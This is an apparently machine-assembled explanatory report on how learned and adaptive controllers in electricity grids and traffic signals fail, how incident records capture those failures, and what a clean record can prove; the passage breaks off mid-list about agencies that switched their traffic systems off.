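# What incident records of early machine learning in infrastructure control show

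## What a learned controller is and how it can fail

A learned controller is a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data, and whose output sets, or feeds directly into, the operation of physical or market infrastructure. The data might be ten years of hourly electricity demand, a summer of readings from a cooling plant or a long history of share prices. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the historical record, so nobody writes out the rule that leads from the inputs to the output. Companies and public operators have tried such systems in traffic control, electricity grids, trading and the cooling of buildings.

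Automation in these fields is much older than machine learning. Grid operators have used algorithms to choose which power stations to run since the 1970s, according to *Unit Commitment and Dispatch* (Ma, 2024), a training course from ISO New England, which runs the grid in the north-eastern United States. Plenty of automated infrastructure has failed without a learned component, and few public incident records identify one. Anyone who wants to judge learned controllers by past failures therefore has to work out which failures involved them.

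### The control loop

Every controller repeatedly measures, predicts or decides, acts, and measures again. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, lists the parts of this cycle. Sensors send measurements to a controller, which works out a response from its set points (the values it should hold) and signals actuators such as valves, breakers and motors. Disturbances then change the process, and the sensors measure the change. A household thermostat, for example, compares a thermometer reading with a target temperature and turns the boiler on or off.

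The electricity grid has a slower, larger control loop. Each day the grid operator forecasts the next day's demand, and the forecast helps determine which power stations start. The operator has to choose early because many stations cannot start quickly. The US Energy Information Administration reported in *About 25% of U.S. power plants can start up within an hour* (2020) that most hydroelectric turbines go from cold to full output in under ten minutes, while almost all nuclear plants need more than twelve hours. PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, schedules the cheapest generation that will cover the forecast plus a reserve of spare supply that it can call on quickly if a plant fails.

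In New England the operator publishes its forecast at 05:30 and 09:30. Offers to sell and bids to buy are due by 10:30, and the operator publishes the schedule by 13:30. At 17:00 it uses a reliability assessment to commit any further plants needed for the next day. On the day itself, software recalculates every five minutes how much each running plant should produce. It can move a plant up or down between its minimum and maximum output, but apart from quick-starting units, it can make little use of plants that were not started the day before.

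Ma's course includes a toy power grid with three plants, all switched off, and one hour of demand to meet.

| Plant | Minimum output | Maximum output | Cost per MWh | Start-up and fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 MW | 100 MW | $10 | $2,000 |
| Y | 100 MW | 150 MW | $30 | $1,000 |
| Z | 75 MW | 300 MW | $40 | $0 |

For a forecast of 100 MW, the cheapest plan is to run X alone, at $3,000. At 101 MW, X is too small and the cheapest plan is Y alone, at $4,030. At 170 MW, the cheapest plan is X and Z together, at $5,950. If the forecast is 100 MW but demand is 170 MW, only X is running and the grid is 70 MW short. If the forecast is 170 MW but demand is 100 MW, X and Z are both running and together produce at least 125 MW, which is 25 MW too much.

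A real schedule is far too large to work out this way, because 32 plants over 24 hours allow about 10^231 combinations of on and off. Software searches for a schedule instead, using equations that people wrote. If the demand forecast comes from a model fitted to past demand, that model is the only learned part of the loop, and a bad forecast can make the whole plan wrong even if the rest of the software works perfectly.

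### Who stands between the model and the equipment

A model can supply a forecast that people act on, recommend an action for them to approve, or control the equipment directly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, called the corresponding modes decision support, co-pilot and active control in a November 2024 white paper.

The demand forecast is decision support. So are two learned tools described in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the operator for about 90% of the state's load. They predict how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, from two hours to a week ahead, and staff consult them when analysing market problems. A co-pilot version of the New England process would propose at 17:00 that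 plant Z start, then wait for an operator to agree. Under active control, the model's output would go to the plant as an instruction.

A learned forecaster and a learned dispatcher differ mostly in how long a person has to notice a mistake. Operators have hours to catch a bad morning forecast, but a dispatcher in the five-minute loop could issue its next instruction before anyone had looked at the last. In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), with seven partner bodies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for owners of critical infrastructure. The agencies warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and they advise owners to limit such control unless a human is in the loop.

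A system's official role can overstate how much people are involved in its decisions, though. The term "decision support" is misleading if a forecast goes straight into the scheduling program without anyone looking at it, or if an operator has lost track of the system and approves whatever it proposes. When judging an incident, it is useful to know whether a person had the time and information to stop the action.

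### Fitted models, adaptive rules and ordinary software

The word "AI" in an incident report is not enough to identify a learned controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC apply it to machine learning, to traditional statistics such as regression, and to logic-based automation that has run factories for decades. A better way to identify a learned controller is to ask where its control rule came from.

A fitted model gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data. Neural networks are fitted models, and so are plain regressions of demand on temperature. The agencies put these two in separate categories, which may be right for security purposes, but both go out of date in the same way when customers change their habits. An adaptive system adjusts to live measurements by rules that engineers wrote by hand. For example, a traffic signal may lengthen its green phase as road detectors count more cars,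 while the formula that sets the timing stays the same. Ordinary software includes the program that searches for the cheapest set of power plants to run and the alarm displays in a control room.

This report sorts incidents into three grades. In a learned case, the public record identifies a component fitted to data. An adaptive case involves a system that adjusts by fixed, hand-written rules. A comparison case happened in ordinary software and is useful for showing how a failure can go unseen or how operators recovered from it. Only a learned case is direct evidence about learned control, but an adaptive case can still teach a good deal about sensor failures, since a learned controller would depend on the same sensors.

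ERCOT staff found that most pricing anomalies in the real-time market came from erroneous data going into the dispatch program, and that some issues could remain undetected for over six months. The account comes from a paper about machine learning, but it is a comparison case here because the dispatch program is an optimiser and the checks that could miss the errors were hand-written rules. The learned component is a tool to detect such errors, which ERCOT was still developing in 2025.

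### Six routes to failure

| Route | What it could look like in the demand forecast |
|---|---|
| Bad or stale inputs | The temperature feed freezes at yesterday's value, and the model forecasts a mild morning. |
| Conditions outside the training data | A cold spell is harsher than any in the historical record. |
| Drift | Households install solar panels, and sunny middays need less power from the grid than they used to. |
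| A faulty update | Engineers retrain the model on a month in which broken meters reported zero demand. |
| Changed parameters | An operator adds a 500 MW correction for a holiday, and nobody removes it. |
| Feedback from the controller's own actions | A forecast of a record peak leads factories to cut their use, and the peak never comes. |

A learned controller can fail because of bad inputs even when the model itself has no flaw. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, lists wrong formats, missing values and corrupted data among the usual problems, and traces them to missing checks on the model's inputs or to bugs in the surrounding software.

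How a model behaves outside its training data depends on its type, which matters for the forecasts made during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (Ahmadi, Zareipour and Leung, 2025) draws this distinction in a study of electricity demand in Alberta. A decision tree sorts past hours into groups with similar conditions and predicts the average demand of the matching group, so its forecast can never exceed the highest demand it was trained on. A linear regression or a neural network combines its inputs in a formula that can produce a number outside the range of the record, but no past observation exists to check whether that number is accurate. ERCOT's battery and large-load tools average seven models, most built from decision trees, and a separate neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

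Drift is a change in the inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, after engineers fit the model. In data drift, the distribution P(*X*) of inputs *X*, such as temperature and hour of day, changes. In concept drift, the relationship P(*Y* | *X*) between those inputs and demand *Y* changes, so the same weather at the same hour goes with a different demand. Rooftop solar causes concept drift. Ma shows New England's demand on 9 April 2023, a sunny day when the midday load on the grid fell below its overnight level. A model fitted before the panels were installed would have predicted the lowest demand at night. Ahmadi and colleagues name batteries and electric cars as other gradual causes, and wildfires and the COVID-19 pandemic as external events that can shift demand.

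Data drift and concept drift differ in how much harm they do. *An Overview of the Prospects and Challenges of Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of energy management in small local grids, lists seasonal variation as data drift, along with sensor wear, recalibration and replaced equipment. But a model trained on several winters should still work in the next one. Concept drift can make a forecast badly wrong even when every input stays within its usual range.

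Retraining is the standard response to drift, but it can introduce faulty updates. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026) retrains its electricity models every month, using the latest month for validation and all earlier data for training. An operator who copies this schedule risks installing a bad model twelve times a year. Validation catches some bad models, but it is a weak defence if the same meter fault affects both the training and validation months, because the model's predictions will then match the faulty data.

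Changed parameters differ from an update because nobody retrains the model. It is still the one that passed its tests, but a setting around it has changed, such as a correction, a limit or a unit of measurement, so tests of the model alone will not find the problem.

Feedback is the hardest of the six to diagnose. The possible uses of machine learning that ERCOT lists include predicting how customers respond to prices and detecting "4CP" activity, in which large users cut consumption during the few peak hours that determine their transmission charges. If customers act on a forecast of a peak, measured demand comes in below it, and the forecast looks wrong even if it would have been right had they not acted. A model retrained on those measurements may learn to predict a lower peak, and customers who trust the new forecast may then see no reason to cut back.

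### Why a controller can get worse without an alarm

Silent degradation is a loss of performance that continues without an alarm or an obvious fault. Ordinary alarms fire when a program crashes, a signal disappears or a reading leaves its permitted range. A forecast of 100 MW on a day that will need 170 MW triggers none of these alarms, because it arrives on time, in the right format and with a plausible value.

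The rest of the system then helps to hide it. Actual demand can differ from the day-ahead forecast, as the US Energy Information Administration's Today in Energy series notes, so grid operators arrange for generators to adjust their output immediately. Reserves cover a further part of the gap. For months, the only sign of a slowly worsening forecast may therefore be heavier use of reserves and of expensive quick-starting plants, without an outage. Each of those days may contain a near miss, a fault that someone catches or that slack in the system absorbs before it does serious harm. Near misses are useful evidence, but operators have little reason to record them.

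An average can also obscure large errors on the days that matter most. If a forecast is off by 2% on 355 days of the year and by 15% on the ten coldest, its average error for the year is still under 2.4%.

Measuring a model's performance requires knowing the right answer. In demand forecasting, meters supply the actual figure within a day or so, and the residual is the difference between that figure and the prediction. For many learned systems, the outcome arrives much later. Naveed and colleagues note that true outcomes are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers watch for shifts in inputs and predictions instead. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with risk decisions such as fraud detection, identifies a weakness in one widely used substitute, a method that estimates accuracy from a model's own confidence. The estimate is typically too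 high under concept drift, when an operator needs it to fall. Models that recommend or control are harder still to evaluate, because nobody observes what the rejected action would have led to.

Nobody has counted how common silent failures are in infrastructure control. The nearest figure comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which covers AI systems in general. In 19 of its 36 publicly verifiable incidents, no monitoring alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the silent cases were infrastructure failures, the kind that set off standard error-rate alerts. The sample is small and can only contain failures that somebody eventually noticed, so the true share of silent ones could well be higher.

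A fallback is the simpler controller, backup model or manual procedure that takes over when operators no longer trust the main system. For the demand forecast, it could simply be the load curve from a similar day last year, corrected by an experienced forecaster. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for instance when a model's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. Such a threshold works only if somebody is measuring the quantity that has gone wrong. Otherwise, a grid operator can schedule plants from a bad forecast for months, even with a sound backup forecast ready every morning.

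## Finding incident records and deciding what they prove

A failed controller enters the public record only if somebody notices the failure and has a reason to publish an account of it. What gets published also depends on who keeps the record, so a collection of incidents is never a random sample of failures. A collection may contain no learned controllers because of how people compiled it, rather than because the controllers worked well.

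### Where the records are

Two public databases collect AI incidents from every sector. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a report and editors group reports of the same event into one incident. Its definition of an incident covers harm and near harm, so a near miss could qualify. But the reports are mostly news articles, and few journalists would write about a demand forecast that made a grid operator buy extra reserves for a month.

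The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. The monitor also uses news articles but automates more of the process. AI writes both the summary of each event and the explanation of why it counts as an incident, so an OECD label may rest only on an AI system's reading of a news story.

Both databases miss incidents involving a learned controller if neither the company nor the press mentions the controller, and both include events in which AI played some other part. Their totals also cover incidents involving chatbots and faked videos, so they can't be used to estimate how often learned control fails.

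The grid industry keeps its own records. After a disturbance in North America, the companies involved can work with NERC and its regional bodies to establish the cause, and some of these investigations end in a short public "lesson learned". NERC's *Event Analysis* describes the programme's purpose as finding causes, tracking corrections and preventing repeats. People from the company where the event happened help write the lesson, so it is much better evidence about causes than a news story.

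Event analysis is voluntary, though. NERC's *SOR 2025 Overview* (2025), a summary of its yearly reliability assessment, contrasts it with the outage and equipment data that companies must submit. Published lessons can also leave out names. RF, the regional body for the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, introduced a June 2025 lesson about failed communication between control centres as three anonymised cases. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a set of slides on the same lesson, calls one of the sites "Control Center B", so readers can't look up what software was running there. Fuller reports exist, but WECC's *Event Analysis & Brief Reports*, the equivalent page for the western grid, restricts them to people who have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

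Labels can also make relevant records hard to find. Joe Weiss, a specialist in control-system security, complained in the trade magazine Control (2025) that NERC had not identified two of its 2025 lessons as cyber incidents, although both involved communication faults that left operators without monitoring and control. Weiss counts such faults as cyber incidents even when they are unintentional, and warns that security teams may never hear of lessons without the label. NERC's lessons have no category for machine learning either, so anyone looking for learned controllers has to read every entry.

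Regulators' enforcement orders tend to give the most detail on causes, because an agency can demand documents and testimony. In January 2025, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the hedge fund manager Two Sigma over weak controls on its trading models. But regulators issue orders only over suspected breaches of the rules, and a cooling model can waste energy for a year without breaching any. Many orders are also settlements, in which the firm neither admits nor denies the findings.

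Surveys and field trials capture some failures that all these records miss. A survey of agencies that run adaptive traffic signals can reveal broken detectors that no newspaper would mention, though the results depend on who replies and what they remember. Field-trial papers usually include how long the system ran, which incident databases omit. But researchers watch a trial more closely than a building manager would watch the same system three years later, and they are more likely to publish a success than a failure.

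### Six questions to put to a record

These records differ so much in length and purpose that it helps to ask the same questions of each one.

1. Was a component of the controller fitted to data? The answer is "yes" only if the record identifies one. "No" also needs evidence, such as a description of the control rule. Otherwise the answer is "not stated".
2. Did the component act or advise? It acted if nobody checked its output first, whatever its official role.
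3. What failed first? A frozen temperature sensor that leads a sound model to a bad forecast is an input failure, even if the report blames the forecast.
4. How long did the fault last before somebody detected it? The clock starts at the first wrong output. The length of the resulting outage is a different number.
5. Who or what noticed? It could be an alarm, an operator, a neighbouring company, an auditor or a customer.
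6. What took over? Possible answers include a backup model, manual control and nothing at all.

The first answer and the evidence for it determine whether the incident is a learned, adaptive or comparison case. If that answer is "not stated", the incident cannot count as a learned case, even if the failure closely resembles one.

The other five answers determine what we can learn from the case. Suppose a utility reports that its demand forecast ran 8% low for six weeks after a change in its meter data. A scheduler noticed that quick-starting plants were running more than usual, and staff went back to last year's load curve. This record gives good answers to questions 3 to 6: the inputs were bad, the error lasted six weeks, a scheduler noticed it, and staff had a simple fallback. It would help an engineer choose a monitor. But it does not identify the forecasting method, which could have been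 a neural network or a spreadsheet formula. Calling the utility to ask which method it used could change the grade.

Ideally, two people code the records separately and compare their answers. Disagreements about the first question matter most because there are usually so few learned cases that reclassifying one can change the findings.

### Two AI incidents without a learned controller

Two OECD entries from August 2026 show why the first question is about the controller rather than the whole incident. In OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure*, AI is the electrical load. Training and running models makes a data centre's power use swing, and these swings cause batteries, generators and cooling units to malfunction or wear out early. An electric arc furnace in a steelworks can also disturb its power supply. The entry does not suggest that any of the data centre's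 models controlled the batteries or the cooling, so it gives no evidence that learned control failed.

In the OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, AI is the attackers' tool. US federal agencies had warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers. These industrial computers operate machinery such as pumps and valves, normally with programs that engineers write by hand.

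| Question | Power fluctuations | Attack scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Was a component of the controller fitted to data? | Not stated; the AI was the load | Not stated; the AI wrote scripts for the attackers |
| Did it act or advise? | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| What failed first? | Equipment exposed to swings in power use | Security of the controllers; no specific breach described |
| How long until detection? | Not stated | Not stated |
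| Who noticed? | Not stated | Federal agencies issued the warning |
| What took over? | Not stated | Not stated |

Neither entry involves a learned controller. Neither is a useful comparison case either, because they do not explain how a failure stayed hidden or how anyone recovered from it. The monitor files both under "Energy, raw materials, and utilities", so a search for AI incidents in the energy sector would return only these two.

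The entry about the attacks is also inconsistent. Its summary describes the attacks as "risking" disruption and damage, while the explanation for the label treats harm or disruption as having already happened. Both passages carry the note "AI generated". An OECD entry is best treated as a lead to the record to code, such as the agencies' original warning or a data-centre operator's own account.

### What 104 grid lessons contain

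NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* briefly summarizes each lesson published since 2015. The edition that runs to 4 March 2024 has 104 entries. None of the summaries mentions a component fitted to data, so this edition contains no identifiable case involving machine learning.

NERC has published more lessons since then, including the two from the first half of 2025 that Weiss discussed, on communication between control centres and on a failed GPS clock. NERC's *Standards, Compliance, and Enforcement Bulletin* (2025) announced another in September, on unstable interactions between the controls of inverter-based resources such as solar farms and batteries. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) added two in June 2026, one on a loss of telecommunications and one titled "SCADA Failover Event". SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the system operators use to see and switch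 distant equipment. None of these five titles mentions machine learning, but a title is weak evidence. NERC had already published a lesson called "SCADA Failover Event" in June 2016, and the shared title does not show whether the same thing went wrong ten years later.

NERC files 41 of the 104 entries under "Communications", which includes most of the control-room software failures. Many of the others concern physical equipment such as breakers, relays and transformers, or hazards such as ice and flooding.

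Some entries are hard to code. Ten describe trouble with a state estimator, a program that works out the condition of the whole grid from incomplete measurements. It counts as ordinary software because its equations come from physics and its model of the grid's layout comes from engineers, although it fits its answer to live data, which sounds like machine learning. Another entry deals with forecasts of high winds. It is coded "not stated" because the summary does not include the forecasting method, though modern weather forecasts may well include fitted models.

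Finding no cases that involved a learned component could mean that grid companies had few learned controllers, or that the ones they had caused no trouble worth reporting. It could also mean that a one-paragraph summary left the component out. Coding the full lessons would help check the last possibility, but not if the company had never identified the component.

The summaries also seldom record how long a fault had existed before anyone noticed it, though they often include the length of an outage, such as 37 minutes without a working state estimator or 67 minutes without SCADA. In one exception, intruders had compromised a remote connection to a capacitor bank for seven months before anyone discovered it. Most of the listed incidents were noticed because operators lost a system or function.

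### Who has to report what

Reporting rules also favour sudden failures, because they generally depend on the damage rather than the type of software that caused it. In the United States, grid companies report serious disturbances under NERC's standard EOP-004 or on the Department of Energy's form OE-417. Cyber security incidents have a separate standard, CIP-008-6. Those reports go to the electricity industry's information-sharing centre and to CISA (RF, 2026).

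Under ERCOT's *Operating Procedure Manual* (2026), control-room staff email the details of any listed event to the head of control-room operations before the shift ends. A brief report for the event analysis programme is due within ten days. These deadlines help later investigators because people write the account while they still remember what they saw, but the deadlines apply only once somebody recognises an event.

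A forecast that becomes less accurate might never count as an incident. NERC's *Industry Advisory* on control-room outages defines the relevant category as a complete loss of SCADA, control or monitoring. An operator whose demand forecast is 15% too low still has all three. If the error leads to a power cut, the company has to report it, but its duties are the same whether or not the forecast came from a learned model.

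The US securities rule Regulation SCI requires exchanges, clearing houses and certain trading platforms to notify the SEC of system disruptions. It does not cover an ordinary investment firm whose own model makes bad trades. The reporting duties on grid companies and exchanges also do not cover traffic signals or the cooling of ordinary buildings.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a reporting duty for learned controllers. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities. High-risk systems include safety components used to operate road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Providers usually have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

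This duty would still not cover many systems and events. A day-ahead demand forecaster may not count as a safety component, and trading models and ordinary building cooling are not on the infrastructure list. A slow loss of accuracy that operators can offset with reserves is neither serious nor irreversible under the Act. Most near misses would go unreported for the same reason.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as critical infrastructure. Companies should check the amended text of the Act before treating either date as binding.

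### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate. Ten incidents in a year would be alarming if 20 learned controllers were running, but reassuring if there were 20,000. A failure rate is the number of incidents divided by the amount of operation, usually measured in system-years (one controller running for one year is one system-year). No public register records how many learned controllers are running in infrastructure or for how long.

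Surveys give a rough idea of where grid companies use machine learning. A NERC survey with 47 responses measured adoption on a scale from 0 to 5. Load prediction, the demand forecasting described earlier, averaged 2.83. Writing switching orders, the step-by-step instructions for connecting and disconnecting equipment, averaged 1.08, and the highest score anyone gave it was 3, which stood for testing.

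No company in the survey had gone beyond testing machine learning for switching orders, so the lack of incidents there is not evidence of safety. The absence of recorded failures in load prediction is more interesting, because some companies may have been relying on learned forecasts, but we can't tell how many from an average. An average of 2.83 among 12 companies could mean that ten were testing and two were a step behind, or that six were at the top of the scale, one was at 4 and five had not started.

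*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024), which covers system operators, utilities and vendors, has similar limits. It reports machine learning in about half of innovations for forecasting demand and renewable energy, while uses such as outage management were a high priority but not yet in place. A share of innovations cannot be converted into system-years. ERCOT has also listed machine-learning applications at other grid operators, but such a list does not give the number of systems or their hours of operation.

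Surveys also depend on respondents knowing which of their tools use machine learning, and some of the people NERC interviewed did not. This makes the count of systems unreliable. It also affects the count of incidents, because a company that does not know its forecasting tool contains a fitted model will not mention the model when the forecast fails.

### What zero incidents can prove

Sometimes the amount of operation is known, for example because a supplier can show how long its controllers have been running. If there have been no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose that failures occur independently, at a constant rate of *r* per system-year. The probability of seeing none in *n* system-years is then

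P(no failures) = e^(−*rn*).

The upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = −ln 0.05, which is about 3, so *r* is about 3/*n*. With no incidents in 50 system-years, the limit is 3/50, or about 6% a year. At that rate, 50 system-years would produce three incidents on average.

Six per cent a year is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate could be far lower, but 50 system-years are too few to show that. A city with 100 such controllers could still have about six failures a year. The supplier would need 300 system-years without an incident to lower the limit to 1% a year.

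The formula cannot turn NERC's list into a failure rate because the 104 entries are incidents and lessons, not years of operation. Nobody knows how many system-years of learned control the list covers. Using 104 as *n* would give a plausible 2.9%, but that figure would be meaningless as a yearly rate.

The calculation also assumes that every failure was detected and reported. If only a fraction *d* were, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). With 50 system-years and half of all failures reported, the limit is 0.12 failures per system-year. If only one in ten is reported, it is 0.6, and the clean record rules out very little. For silent degradation, *d* could easily be that low. A supplier that reports "no incidents" should therefore also explain what it was measuring and who would have noticed a bad output.

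Independence is often the weakest assumption. Controllers from the same supplier may receive the same faulty update at the same time, and a cold spell can push every demand forecast in a region outside its training data at once. Fifty controllers that ran through one mild winter and five that ran through ten winters both supply 50 system-years, so the rule of three gives both the same 6% limit. However, the ten-winter record is much more likely to include weather in which a forecast fails.

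## How adaptive traffic signals failed when detectors did

Adaptive traffic signals depend on detectors to count vehicles, and detectors often go wrong. Agencies have run these signals for decades, so there is a fairly long record of how automatic controllers respond to bad inputs.

### How a signal divides its green time

A traffic signal repeats a cycle in which each group of movements gets a turn of green, called a phase. The most important settings are the length of the cycle, the share of green each phase gets, and the offset, which is the delay between the start of green at one intersection and the next. A good offset lets a group of cars get one green light after another.

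A fixed-time signal takes these settings from a timetable. An actuated signal also uses detectors to end a green early when no more cars are coming, or to extend it up to a limit. An adaptive signal recalculates the settings themselves from measured traffic. *Chat2SPaT* (2025), a paper on managing signal plans with a language model, reports that agencies still use fixed-time control most, mainly because of cost and reliability.

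Two of the best-known adaptive systems are SCOOT, from Britain, and SCATS, from Sydney. *Adaptive Traffic Control Systems* (2010), a survey of agencies published by the US National Academies as NCHRP Synthesis 403, describes where each system places its detectors. SCOOT's are far upstream, near the exit of the previous intersection, while SCATS's are at the stop line. In both systems, engineers wrote the rules that turn detector readings into green time, so SCOOT, SCATS and most other early systems are adaptive cases, not learned ones. Failures of actuated signals get the same grade because their rules are also hand-written, although traffic engineers do not call those signals adaptive.

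### A detector that misses half the traffic

Suppose a main road and a side road meet at a signal with a 100-second cycle. Changing from one phase to the other uses up 10 seconds, which leaves 90 seconds of green. For each road the controller measures a demand ratio, the rate at which vehicles arrive divided by the rate at which they could cross if the light stayed green. The ratio is 0.45 for the main road and 0.15 for the side road. A simple adaptive rule shares the green in proportion:

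main road: 90 × 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 67.5 s

side road: 90 × 0.15 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 22.5 s

A ratio of 0.15 means that the side road needs 15 seconds of green per cycle to clear its traffic, so 22.5 seconds is plenty. If the side road's detector starts to miss every second vehicle, the measured ratio drops to 0.075, and the side road gets 90 × 0.075 / 0.525 = 12.9 seconds. It still needs 15, so its queue grows, while the main road gets 77.1 seconds although it needs only 45.

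The controller's own data contain no sign of a fault. Based on the measured ratio, the side road needs 7.5 seconds of green and gets 12.9, so the control-room display shows normal operation. The table gives results for other error rates, assuming each road can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour on a continuous green.

| Side-road vehicles missed | Measured ratio | Side-road green | Growth of the queue |
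|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 22.5 s | None |
| 25% | 0.113 | 18.0 s | None |
| 40% | 0.090 | 15.0 s | None, but no green to spare |
| 50% | 0.075 | 12.9 s | 39 vehicles an hour |
| Two-thirds | 0.050 | 9.0 s | 108 vehicles an hour |

Spare green time makes up for the error until the detector misses more than 40% of vehicles. A busier intersection has less spare green time. With ratios of 0.60 and 0.20, the side road gets too little green once its detector misses about 14% of vehicles. The same faulty detector can therefore be a near miss at 11:00 and cause a growing queue at 17:00.

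The detector's position also matters. The table assumes that the controller counts vehicles as they arrive. If it counted them as they left, a short green would lower the next count, because fewer vehicles would get across. With half of them missed, the bad input would also cause a feedback failure, in which the side road's green would shrink from 12.9 seconds to 11.3, 10.0 and 9.0 over the next three cycles, and then keep shrinking to whatever minimum the engineers had set.

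Most adaptive signal systems can replace missing detector data with historical counts for the same day of the week and time. But they do this only after identifying the detector as failed, and they may not identify one that still counts half the traffic.

### How often detectors go wrong

The best field evidence comes from a preliminary check in an Oregon study, *Improving Adaptive/Responsive Signal Control Performance* (Smaglik, Sobie and colleagues, 2017). The study was meant to evaluate video and radar detectors against inductive loops, the coils of wire under the road surface that register passing vehicles. The researchers first had to confirm that the loops worked, so they compared 15 minutes of output from each of 40 loops, at four intersections, with video.

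Over half of the 40 loops had an error rate above 10%, counting both missed vehicles and false detections. One loop missed 18 of 27 calls (a call is the signal a detector sends when it registers traffic). Another missed all five of its calls. A third sent 40 false calls, compared with eight real ones. Five loops missed more than 40% of their calls, the level at which the side road in the example has no spare green time left.

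These figures don't establish a fault rate for Oregon or anywhere else. The study used sites with two kinds of detector, most of the bad loops were at two of the four intersections, and the test lasted only 15 minutes. Four of the five worst loops had 12 or fewer calls to register. The intersections also ran ordinary timing, so nobody observed an adaptive system reacting to the errors. The study does show that badly inaccurate loops can stay in service at working intersections.

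Standard diagnostics would probably miss many such loops. *Automated Identification of Traffic Detector Malfunctions* (Smaglik, Riffle and colleagues, 2022), from a later Oregon project, includes a controller supplier's account of how its software identifies a bad detector. The software checks for detectors that send no calls for a set time, send a single call for too long, or send implausibly many calls. A loop that counts every second car could pass all three tests. The paper's example is a loop that fails for three minutes and then works for one. Finding it requires checking the quality of the counts, for instance by comparing them with those from neighbouring detectors.

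*Impact of Communication/Detection Degradation on Advanced Traffic Management Systems Operations* (Lin, Fabregas and colleagues, 2009) surveyed 34 Florida traffic agencies that maintained about 12,000 signals. Agencies with advanced management systems estimated that 10% to 20% of their intersections had at least one malfunctioning detector at any time. Many agencies relied on contractors for repairs, and some repairs waited because it was expensive to call a contractor out for one or two loops. The estimate covers only faults the agencies had noticed, so it probably misses most of the half-working loops that the Oregon researchers found.

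### When a dead detector gets too much green

A detector that fails completely usually has the opposite effect from the one in the worked example. The controller treats it as a constant request for green so that nobody on that approach waits forever. The green phase then runs to its limit in every cycle, even when the road is empty, leaving less green time for the other roads.

Lin and colleagues simulated this on corridors of actuated signals in Florida, using 1,209 models with different combinations of failed detectors. On Fruitville Road in Sarasota, the westbound trip in the evening peak took 216 seconds with every detector working and 364 seconds in the degraded case. The study gives the loss as 40%, but it divides by the longer time. Compared with the trip on a working corridor, the degraded one takes 68% longer. (Anyone who looks up these figures should know that the column headings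 for the two travel times are swapped.)

The location of detector failures mattered as much as their number. On the same road in the morning, faults at one intersection, Orange Avenue, caused a large part of the eastbound delay. Some failures sped up traffic in one direction while slowing it in the other. Failures had less effect on congested roads, presumably because a side road with a constant queue would have used its full green time anyway.

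A similar failure happened on a real road in Indiana. *Integrating Traffic Signal Performance Measures into Agency Business Processes* (Day, Bullock and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers searched the logs of more than 200 intersections for phases that ran to their limit at least five times between 02:00 and 03:00, when heavy traffic is an unlikely explanation. The search led them to US 421, a busy road near Indianapolis. Technicians found that several detector cards, which pass the loops' readings to the controller, were missing from the control cabinets at two intersections, and nobody could immediately say why.

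Technicians repaired or replaced seven cards along the corridor. At 99th Street, the share of northbound vehicles that arrived on a green light then rose from 56.1% to 83.7%. Faulty detection elsewhere at the intersection had upset the northbound signal timing, so testing only the northbound detectors, which had been working all along, would not have revealed the problem.

The US 421 case involved adaptive signals, and it answers most of the six questions from the previous section. The signals acted without approval, the input hardware failed first, and engineers noticed the problem only because they checked the logs. The controllers' built-in safeguard had taken over and caused the delay. Many modern controllers can log detector faults themselves, but Day and colleagues say agencies often leave this function unused or program it incorrectly.

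### What the agencies reported

The National Academies survey of adaptive systems proper has answers from 45 agencies, 34 in North America and 11 elsewhere. About 53% said that an alarm notifies the operators after a major detector failure, while another 16% said that their system carries on as if nothing had happened, without alerting anyone. When detectors fail, 26% said that the signals return to a timetable, and about 25% said that the system uses historical traffic data. According to the survey, signals can run like this for hours or days before anyone sees a change if the underlying timing is good.

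Most users did not think their system's performance had declined over the years. This is somewhat reassuring, but the engineers on US 421 had to search the logs to find a fault that had left nearly half of northbound drivers arriving on red.

Agencies listed skipped phases among the system's unpleasant surprises. A skipped phase can leave drivers waiting through a whole cycle without a green. One agency called this a recurring problem, and another had seen it early in its deployment. Another complaint was that the system was a "black box" whose operation was difficult to explain. SCOOT and SCATS used hand-written rules, so an engineer could in principle look up why either had shortened a green, but the staff who answered drivers' phone calls could not necessarily do so.

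A few agencies had switched their systems off. The reasons included:

- badly placed detectors and other operational problems;
- budget cuts, staff reassignments and construction work that removed detectors, all at about the same time;
- incompatibility with the signals that control entry to motorways;
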